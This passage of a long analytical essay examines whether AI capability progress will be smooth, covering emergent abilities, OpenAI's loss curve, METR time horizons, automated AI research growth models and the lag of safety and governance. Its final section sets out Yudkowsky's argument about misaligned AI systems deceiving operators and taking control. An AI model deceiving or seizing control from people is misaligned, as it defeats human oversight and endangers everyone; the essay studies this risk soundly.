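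Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the leaps came mostly from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. As in the 20-step example earlier, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 60 percent of the time gets the whole sum right about 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit, it gets 59 percent of the sums right.

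Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, giving credit according to how close each answer was, and the curve became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. The researchers could also produce emergence in image-recognition networks that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

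Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this argument in their 2022 paper. They granted that all-or-nothing marking could disguise steady improvement, but pointed out that sudden gains also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model does not have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues count multiple-choice marking as one of the two methods that make steady improvement look sudden. It records only whether the model ranked the right answer highest, so a slow rise in that answer's probability appears as a sudden gain when it overtakes the others.

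The leaps are partly artifacts of all-or-nothing scoring, but those scores track some harms better than smooth ones do. An attack on a hospital's computers that is nearly right, for example, usually fails. A smooth score helps only if the developer is watching it before the leap, and Shah and colleagues concede that researchers may be picking smooth measures in hindsight. Once a model has learned to add, it is easy to find a measure on which it was improving all along, but beforehand researchers have many candidate measures and no way to know which of them predicts a useful ability.

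### Arguments that future AI will be different

Shah and colleagues also concede that people can find new ways of using a model that improve its ability at little cost. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods, including prompting a model to reason step by step and giving it a web browser. Most of the methods improved results on the relevant test by as much as a fivefold increase in training computing power would have, and adapting a model to use one typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

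This is a jump relative to spending, because a developer who spends 1 percent more gets what would otherwise have required 400 percent more. A fivefold gain is a little over two doublings, which is probably small enough for Google DeepMind's plan to handle, provided that such discoveries come one at a time. If developers found several in a row that worked together, the gains would multiply, and three would be equivalent to a 125-fold increase in computing power.

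Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued for much larger jumps in two 2008 blog posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight...* and its sequel, which listed five sources of abrupt gains. A cascade is a series of improvements in which each makes the next possible, as may have happened in the evolution of the human brain. A cycle is a cascade that repeats, like a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is one idea that makes many problems easier to solve. Recursion happens when a system improves the process that improves it. "Magic" was his word for sources nobody has thought of yet.

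Google DeepMind's framework includes a response to each of these, though some responses are better than others. Shah and colleagues classify cycles and recursion as acceleration, which their continuity assumption permits, so Yudkowsky's worry still applies in full.

Insight is a harder case because a good enough idea needs almost no input. Shah and colleagues can only reply that a single new technique is unlikely to outperform existing ones by a wide margin. A cascade amounts to a threshold effect, and for that they rely on the historical record. The record is also the only possible answer to "magic", and a better one than it looks, because Grace's ten jumps include those whose causes nobody foresaw.

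All this relies heavily on the record of other technologies, which offers little evidence about jumps equivalent to a few years of progress. The figures that developers have published since April 2025 are better evidence because they come from AI itself.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Log-perplexity, or loss, measures how badly it does this. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens.

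Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. The models predicted internal OpenAI code that they had not seen in training. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each into a typical probability for the correct next token.

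| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent |

Small differences in loss compound with each token. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

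*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years, and at the new rate it takes less than one. METR later estimated that the decline was four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted.

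*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects some of the bend could be an artifact. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and after GPT-4 it changed how it splits text into tokens, which may alter the average. Mowshowitz doubts that either explains the whole shape. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear because the loss had not flattened beforehand. The two companies used different text, so nobody can compare the curves point by point.

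OpenAI's loss therefore broke from its trend in calendar time. Google DeepMind's assumption is about progress relative to inputs such as computation, and the graph doesn't test it because the horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka wanted the same plot against the amount of computation used in training. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, predict that progress will slow if runs grow by a steady factor each year. A sevenfold speed-up must mean that inputs suddenly grew much faster, that OpenAI found much better methods, or both.

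gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the most economical explanation. By common report OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, known as Spud, that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its problems, the company could then apply the accumulated improvements and the extra computers it had built in the meantime, in several quick steps. The curve looks flat and then steep because a backlog cleared.

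A rough calculation supports this. Outside estimates put the computing power behind GPT-4 at about eight times that behind GPT-3.5, which is three doublings. Loss fell by 0.08 between them, or about 0.027 per doubling. At that rate, the further fall to 0.76 needed between five and six doublings, which is about a 50-fold increase in computing power or its equivalent in better methods. Spread over the three and a half years after GPT-4's release, that is about threefold a year. The true requirement is probably higher, since each doubling tends to reduce loss by less than the one before, but threefold a year is low enough to leave a lot of room for that. On these numbers, the overall progress from GPT-4 was unremarkable, though the pause partway through was unusual.

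This is not proof, and OpenAI has not published the computing power or research effort behind the 13 models. Even a graph against computing power would not show the effect of better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with each year's public recipes and public text from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text had cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, while better model designs had cut it only 3.7-fold. If that holds for large models, a developer could bend its loss curve by improving its training text, without buying more chips. Whether this counted as a jump would depend on how much research the better text had taken.

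### Progress that the loss curve does not record

If loss measured general capability, other measures should have shown a break at the same time, but they did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note, says that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broad index that combines scores from many tests, nor METR's own equivalent shows a break in early 2026. On both indexes, fast progress in 2026 continued an already fast trend.

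The opposite happened with OpenAI's earlier models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about eleven months later. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure the effect of this stage. He published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki.

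OpenAI's o3 looks like a jump when its capabilities are plotted against pretraining computing power, because they rose a lot with no increase in that input. The rise may be quite gentle when plotted against all the computing power OpenAI used, including for reinforcement learning and for the extra reasoning behind each answer, but OpenAI has not published those amounts. The shift to reasoning models was the largest change of method since Google DeepMind's studies, and a forecast based on pretraining alone would have been badly wrong.

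METR hypothesizes that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long written reasoning before an answer. Progress in the second ability can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured this effect in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the index still rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. About half the progress would therefore not show up in the loss.

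Growth on the broad capability indexes did speed up once, in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability sped up around then, while the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, continued on a linear trend. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and developers had probably not trained for those conditions. The acceleration therefore looks more like the result of effort, which is an input, than a sudden general gain in intelligence.

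According to a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a LessWrong writer, progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its speedup. If AI help with research had caused the speedups, one would not expect OpenAI's to come first, when such help was still poor. The pattern would fit a single useful method that the two companies adopted at different times.

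That is a departure from the trend over time, and possibly a modest one from the trend in inputs, and it fits within Google DeepMind's limits. It is also relevant to the paper's claim that a new technique within the current way of building AI was unlikely to win by a wide margin. Reasoning models existed when Shah and colleagues wrote, but the method later doubled the rate of progress. A doubling over several years is not a jump, but a planner who extended the 2022 to 2024 trend would have prepared for models about a year behind those available by spring 2026.

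The loss data are also easier to interpret in hindsight than to use for prediction. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's own account places the start of groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Loss had been a smooth, well-known quantity for years, so someone could have forecast roughly when it would reach 0.76, but not that groundbreaking mathematics would begin there. A safety planner needs both forecasts, because a developer who could predict loss perfectly still would not know which safeguards to build.

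### The size of the Mythos Preview gain

The clearest candidate for a jump in a single dangerous skill is Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access in April 2026. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, meaning turning known weaknesses into working attacks. It was unclear whether the model was also much better in practice at finding flaws.

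The model arrived seven months ahead of the trend line, so safeguards against such a model planned for the trend-line date would have been seven months late. This departure is still far smaller than a jump from being unable to do a task to mastering it, and it concerns one part of one skill.

The size of the departure in inputs is unknown, because Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used in training or how much of that went to hacking tasks. A modest increase in spending could account for it. If computing power for the best models grows fivefold a year, a model trained with about 2.6 times the expected amount would arrive seven months early. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was considerably larger. If so, Anthropic got ahead of the trend by spending more at once, and there was no jump in Google DeepMind's sense. But people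 outside the company learned of the larger training run only when they learned of the model, so the absence of a jump in that sense gave them little protection.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and might have settled the matter, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its summary estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

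A faster trend and a single jump can look alike when there are few data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways, assuming that one of its unnamed models was from the Mythos family. METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration, but a jump at Mythos followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep as before fitted quite well. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which description is right, and outsiders do not have the spending figures that could distinguish them.

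### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the task-completion time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model can do. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, its 50 percent horizon is two hours, however quickly the model itself works. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR can check the results automatically.

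In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR 2026). Recent progress has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months and reports that METR found some abilities still growing exponentially in its November 2026 update. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. As with the indexes, this is an acceleration over time, and nobody has shown it to be a jump.

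Part of the smoothness comes from METR's method. METR gives each model many tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success declines as the tasks get longer. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this curve makes a steady exponential trend almost inevitable, since a model that solves one more task than the last will land near the line. This is partly right. If METR had ten tasks for every doubling of length, a model that solved ten more tasks than its predecessor would have twice the horizon, so steady gains in the raw score would become exponential growth. The method smooths out small surprises, but the graph would still show a large one. A model that suddenly solved thirty more tasks would have eight times the horizon.

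Medium-sized jumps are hard to detect. Even after METR enlarged its set of tasks, the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. That is more than one doubling, or about five months of progress at the current pace. A jump as big as the one Epoch AI found in Mythos's exploits could almost fit within that range. METR had also measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

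ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human task times affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the calculation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty matters less for Google DeepMind's purposes, because a safety plan depends more on the growth rate than on the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias in the growth rate, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

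In its *Progress Report* (2026), covering the period to February, METR described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to the graph, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure therefore became unreliable around the time a sudden gain was most likely, so a flat or noisy stretch at the top of the graph would be little help in judging whether one had happened.

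The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that they are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

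These results matter for the word "general" in Google DeepMind's assumption. Nearly all the smooth curves come from tasks that a computer can mark, because developers can train on such tasks and researchers can easily measure performance on them. Models are good at these tasks but still weak at deciding what is worth doing, and there is no long series of scores for that kind of judgment to extrapolate from. METR's graph plots horizons against release dates and, like the other measures, leaves out how much developers spent on reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

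## Automated research and progress that is smooth but very fast

Most public graphs plot AI progress against time, so they show little about the inputs behind it. One of those inputs, research effort, used to come from people, and a company can only hire people so fast. AI systems now supply some of it, and a company can run as many copies of them as its computers allow. Better AI can then do more research, which produces better AI, so progress itself makes the inputs grow faster.

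Shah and colleagues count this work as research effort, so capabilities could leap in a short calendar time without violating their assumption of approximate continuity. In the notation used earlier, dC/dx would stay moderate while dx/dt rose sharply.

Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research each day, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

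### The growth model

To weigh these effects, Shah and colleagues use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let I be research effort. The model gives the rate at which A grows:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency halves the percentage gain from the same effort. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work.

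Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers c. The amount of research it gets through is then c multiplied by its efficiency, so I = cA. Putting that into the equation and multiplying both sides by A gives:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If γ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If γ is above 1, each takes less time, and efficiency becomes infinite on a finite date. That is impossible in reality, so the model must break down at some point, though it might describe a great deal of progress first. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. γ is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so doublings speed up when r is greater than 1.

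Solving the equation shows that A's doubling time is proportional to A^(1−γ), so each doubling takes 2^(1−γ) times as long as the last. When λ = 1, this can also be shown without calculus. Each doubling needs 2^β times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers are now twice as efficient, so they do it at twice the speed. If r is 1.25, β is 0.8, so each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last and takes 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.83, β is about 1.2, so each doubling needs 2.3 times as much research and takes 1.15 times as long.

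The figure of 0.83 is an estimate for computer chess, the field with the best data. Shah and colleagues take it from a study by Ege Erdil and others, who gave it a standard error of 0.15, so it is only a little over one standard error below the runaway threshold of 1. In four other fields with poorer data, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate of r was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible and that they should prepare for it, which is about as much as the data can support.

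Small differences in r have large consequences. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, roughly the pace at which language-model software improved between 2012 and 2023.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 4.6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.3 months | 8 months | 29 months |
| All ten doublings | 3.9 years | 6.7 years | 13.7 years |

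Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 1.25, infinitely many more doublings fit into the following 15 months.

### Experiments and computers

Shah and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the model. It treats research as pure thinking, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas by training AI models, so it is too optimistic about growth. It is also too conservative in holding the stock of computers fixed, since companies keep buying more.

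The first flaw is large enough to reverse the result. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. If the computing power available for experiments stays fixed while AI supplies the labour, and λ = 1, then γ = 0.55 − β + 1. At β = 0.8, the value that produced the runaway case above, γ is 0.75, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. Growth would run away only if β were below 0.55, which means r, as first defined, would have to exceed about 1.8.

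If the company's whole stock of computers also grows at a steady rate, this version of the model settles into steady exponential growth, and at β = 0.8 software efficiency grows four times as fast as the stock. If the stock doubled every year, software efficiency would double every three months. The exponents are guesses, but the model shows that progress could become fast enough to cause trouble for people who work at human speed, even if growth never became explosive in the mathematical sense.

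### Whether runaway growth counts as a jump

Shah and colleagues count a drastic enough acceleration as a jump because its implications would be similar to a jump's, but their footnote limits this to acceleration relative to inputs.

The growth model shows how much the restriction excludes. In the runaway case with r = 1.25, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, so progress per unit of research keeps slowing right up to the explosion. If software efficiency is a fair stand-in for general capability, the footnote would apply only if β were negative, that is, if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. A decade of doublings at the old pace could happen in a year or less without meeting the footnote's definition of a jump.

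The restriction makes sense for a developer that forecasts its next model from its inputs, since that forecast would still work. But the footnote counts acceleration as a jump because of its implications, and these depend on who is affected. Progress that stays smooth relative to the developer's research effort does not help a regulator who needs a year to write a rule.

The model's measure of research effort can also hide unexpected progress. Effort is cA, so A, the output of research, is also part of the measure of its input. If a new model turned out to be twice as good a researcher as anyone had expected, measured research effort would double when the company put it to work, and everything it then discovered would look on trend. Plotted against the stock of computers c, which never changes, the whole explosion would be a vertical line. Google DeepMind could avoid hiding such improvements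 by fixing in advance how it counts AI research effort, for instance by the computing power it assigns to AI researchers, and by treating an unexpected improvement in their quality as a surprise.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026

By late 2026 there were measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The most thorough is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which later declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

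The main public evidence for METR's estimate of a doubled pace is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is much weaker evidence about messier work.

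For the continuity assumption, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, Anthropic is an early example of what Google DeepMind described, in which progress speeds up in calendar time because AI adds to research effort.

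Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump with no change in the trend, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz was not surprised, but he notes that Greenblatt, a specialist in the subject, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Google DeepMind assumes that progress will be predictable as well as smooth, but in this case a specialist's forecast was far too low.

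Two commentators offer other explanations. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got OpenAI's 2024 gain from reasoning models a year late. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI from the public version, so outsiders cannot test this properly. Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers, but argues that faster researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. When he counts the growth in that computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. On Tadepalli's account, inputs still explain the progress, but the input that matters is computing power for research, which a government could measure and limit. He thinks this favours rules that restrict it.

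The speedup of individual researchers is harder to estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, infers it from the doubled pace of progress. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. If only the software part has sped up, it must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must be four to nine times as productive. Ideas have also become harder to find, which raises her guess to about ten times. She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic staff, asked informally, put the figure at about twelve.

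Tadepalli's point would lower Cotra's figure considerably. By Greenblatt's equation, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour. Tripling both labour and computing power for experiments has the same effect. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Assuming each line of code is as good as before, he found that every standard economic model implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

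OpenAI published its own measurements in November, and they are much more uneven. Without help, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. By September, OpenAI had calculated that agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

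None of these figures translates directly into faster progress. OpenAI said in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably would not keep up with measures such as code written and experiments run. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. If a team codes ten times as fast but takes just as long to decide what to try next, its research will not advance ten times as fast.

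### Whether safety work would speed up too

Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety work as well. Progress that leaps ahead in calendar time would then be closer to the trend when measured against the amount of thinking done to prepare for it. They believe AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety. OpenAI made the same argument when it wrote that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

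Shah gave a fuller version of the argument to 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He expects alignment research to consist mostly of looking at what goes wrong with current models, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few, and fixing it with ordinary machine-learning experiments. He thinks this work still differs a lot from capability research, but that the differences will be fairly small by the time AI can automate research. AI should then speed up both about equally, he argues, provided the developer is willing to devote the necessary computing power to alignment research.

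That condition is demanding, because the company could have used the computing power for safety experiments to build a better product, and the temptation to do so grows as research with that computing power becomes more productive. Google DeepMind's paper does not commit the company to reserving any particular share for safety.

The argument also assumes that waiting for people slows both kinds of research equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of capability research and 25 percent of safety research has to wait for people. AI does the rest, first at ten times human speed and later at a hundred times.

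| Speed of AI on its own share | Overall speed of capability research | Overall speed of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 3.9 times |

The gap widens as the AI speeds up, because the overall pace depends more and more on the share of the work that humans do. In this example, safety research can never go more than four times as fast as before.

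Safety work may need more human attention than capability research. A computer can often score a capability experiment, but a person has to judge whether a well-behaved model is honest or only producing what its testers want to see. Models are still poor at some of this work, as Kinniment and colleagues found when they had models design tests for AI systems. Shah and colleagues want people to be able to verify AI-produced safety research efficiently, and they describe the handover to AI as a period of elevated risk in which people will have to make decisions quickly by human standards. But the gap might be small. Human work also slows capability research, as OpenAI's account of its own priorities shows, and if people had to do the same share of both kinds of research, the table's two columns would be identical. Nobody has published a measurement of either share.

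The answer works less well outside the laboratory, and Shah largely agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that good outcomes also depend on governance, which takes very different skills from machine learning. He said AI that can speed up research might not speed up governance much, and that people in government might not want to use it for that anyway. If he had to change careers, he said, working out how to speed up governance is one of the two things he would do.

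Suppose that, in the growth model's runaway case, a legislature takes two years to pass a law. If it starts when the first eight-month doubling begins, AI software will have doubled in efficiency between three and four times by the time the law passes. If it waits until seven doublings have gone by, a little over three years in, the law will pass after the date when the model's curve reaches infinity. Testing would also fall behind. A team that needs three months to test a system and repair its faults can finish within a single doubling for the first eight doublings. From the ninth on, the software will have doubled in efficiency again before the repairs are done.

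Even at the present pace, outside review arrives late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Because progress was twice as fast as before, the delay was equivalent to more than seven months at the old pace. METR had extensive access and the company's cooperation, so a regulator without either would presumably be slower.

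Developers can affect the speed of this loop, which depends partly on how much computing power they give it. Shah told 80,000 Hours that if his teams found themselves unprepared for a coming problem, Google DeepMind might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. Extra AI researchers could not give legislators and reviewers more time, but a pause would. However, a developer that relied on safety research keeping pace would have little reason to pause.

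### How long an explosion might take

Shah accepts that an intelligence explosion is likely eventually, but doubts that it is close. According to Wiblin's summary, he expects years rather than months between the first automation of AI research and a full explosion, because the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient, and their costs will take time to fall.

Shah distinguishes tools from researchers. In the economic models he relies on, growth kept accelerating for most of history because richer societies supported more people, who had more ideas. Better tools have a weaker effect. Software now does most of the circuit drawing that chip designers once did by hand, which has probably made each designer about ten times as productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept rising along the same steady trend. Shah considers the "superhuman coder" a tool, like the microscope.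 It would write any program a researcher asked for, but it would have ideas only about code, which he considers less than half of AI research. In his view, runaway growth would begin only once AI systems that have their own ideas across the whole field could be copied freely, because they would then act like a growing population.

Shah said he would measure AI progress and watch for acceleration rather than try to settle the matter by argument. He pointed to a combined score, built with Epoch AI from many benchmarks, that had risen along a nearly straight line since 2020. Calling the trend nearly straight was already generous in December 2025, given the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found in most of its measures. Eleven months later, METR found acceleration on a similar index, so by Shah's own test the evidence has moved against him.

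A powerful new tool could make the trend in AI capabilities steeper once and leave it straight afterwards, while AI that acts like a growing population of researchers should make it steeper repeatedly. So far, Anthropic's public scores look roughly straight on either side of a single bend, which is consistent with both. Another clear bend in 2027, without a matching surge in computing power, would be strong evidence that AI progress had begun to accelerate itself.

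AI researchers are divided about what would follow. In surveys since 2016, which Shah and colleagues cite, most gave at least about even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. But the median researcher gave only a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of that point.

In the growth model, whether the explosion takes "years" depends partly on how long the first doubling takes. With r = 1.25 and λ = 1, the whole explosion takes 7.7 times as long as the first doubling, or about five years if that doubling takes eight months. If the first automated researchers are already cheap and fast, and the first doubling takes two months, the explosion takes 15 months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on Shah's expectation that these researchers will be expensive, which a developer could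 check early by recording what its first ones cost.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and Shah is right, a full explosion would not come before about 2030. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive by late 2027 if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds.

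## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for systems that could take control

Yudkowsky thinks the danger would be extreme even if AI progress were as smooth as Google DeepMind assumes, and slow enough for researchers to study each model thoroughly before training the next. He argues that they could practise only on systems too weak to take control from people, and would then have to get the first stronger one right. He expects progress to be fast, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

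### The argument from the first try

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022, in a long numbered list of what he called "lethalities". He repeated it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. It comes down to four steps:

1. At some point AI systems become able to take control from humans if they try.
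2. If those systems are misaligned and do try, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
3. Every test before that point involves systems that cannot take control, so no test reproduces the conditions that matter.
4. Methods for aligning AI therefore have to work the first time developers use them on a system that could take control.

The critical transition is the passage from systems that could not take control to systems that could. None of the four steps concerns how quickly AI gets there. The argument also does not require a single dominant AI, since Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine thousands of AIs waiting for a day when a change of strategy would succeed. Max Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the AI in the book's fictional takeover cannot improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument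 does not need an intelligence explosion.

This problem differs from ordinary engineering because failures can't be corrected. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that with unlimited retries people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years. He also thought time was limited, because he expected about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In his view, either the lack of retries or the time limit alone would be terrifying by historical standards, and humanity faces both. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is useful, but they get only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

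Most of the dispute is about the step concerning tests. Yudkowsky accepted that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems. But he argued that they cannot train a dangerous system the way they train a chatbot, by letting it act, seeing whether it kills or deceives its operators, and correcting it. They have to train it, or its predecessors, under safe conditions and hope that the training carries over. Yudkowsky and Soares call the safe and dangerous periods "Before" and "After" in their book's online supplement, which a commenter quotes under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

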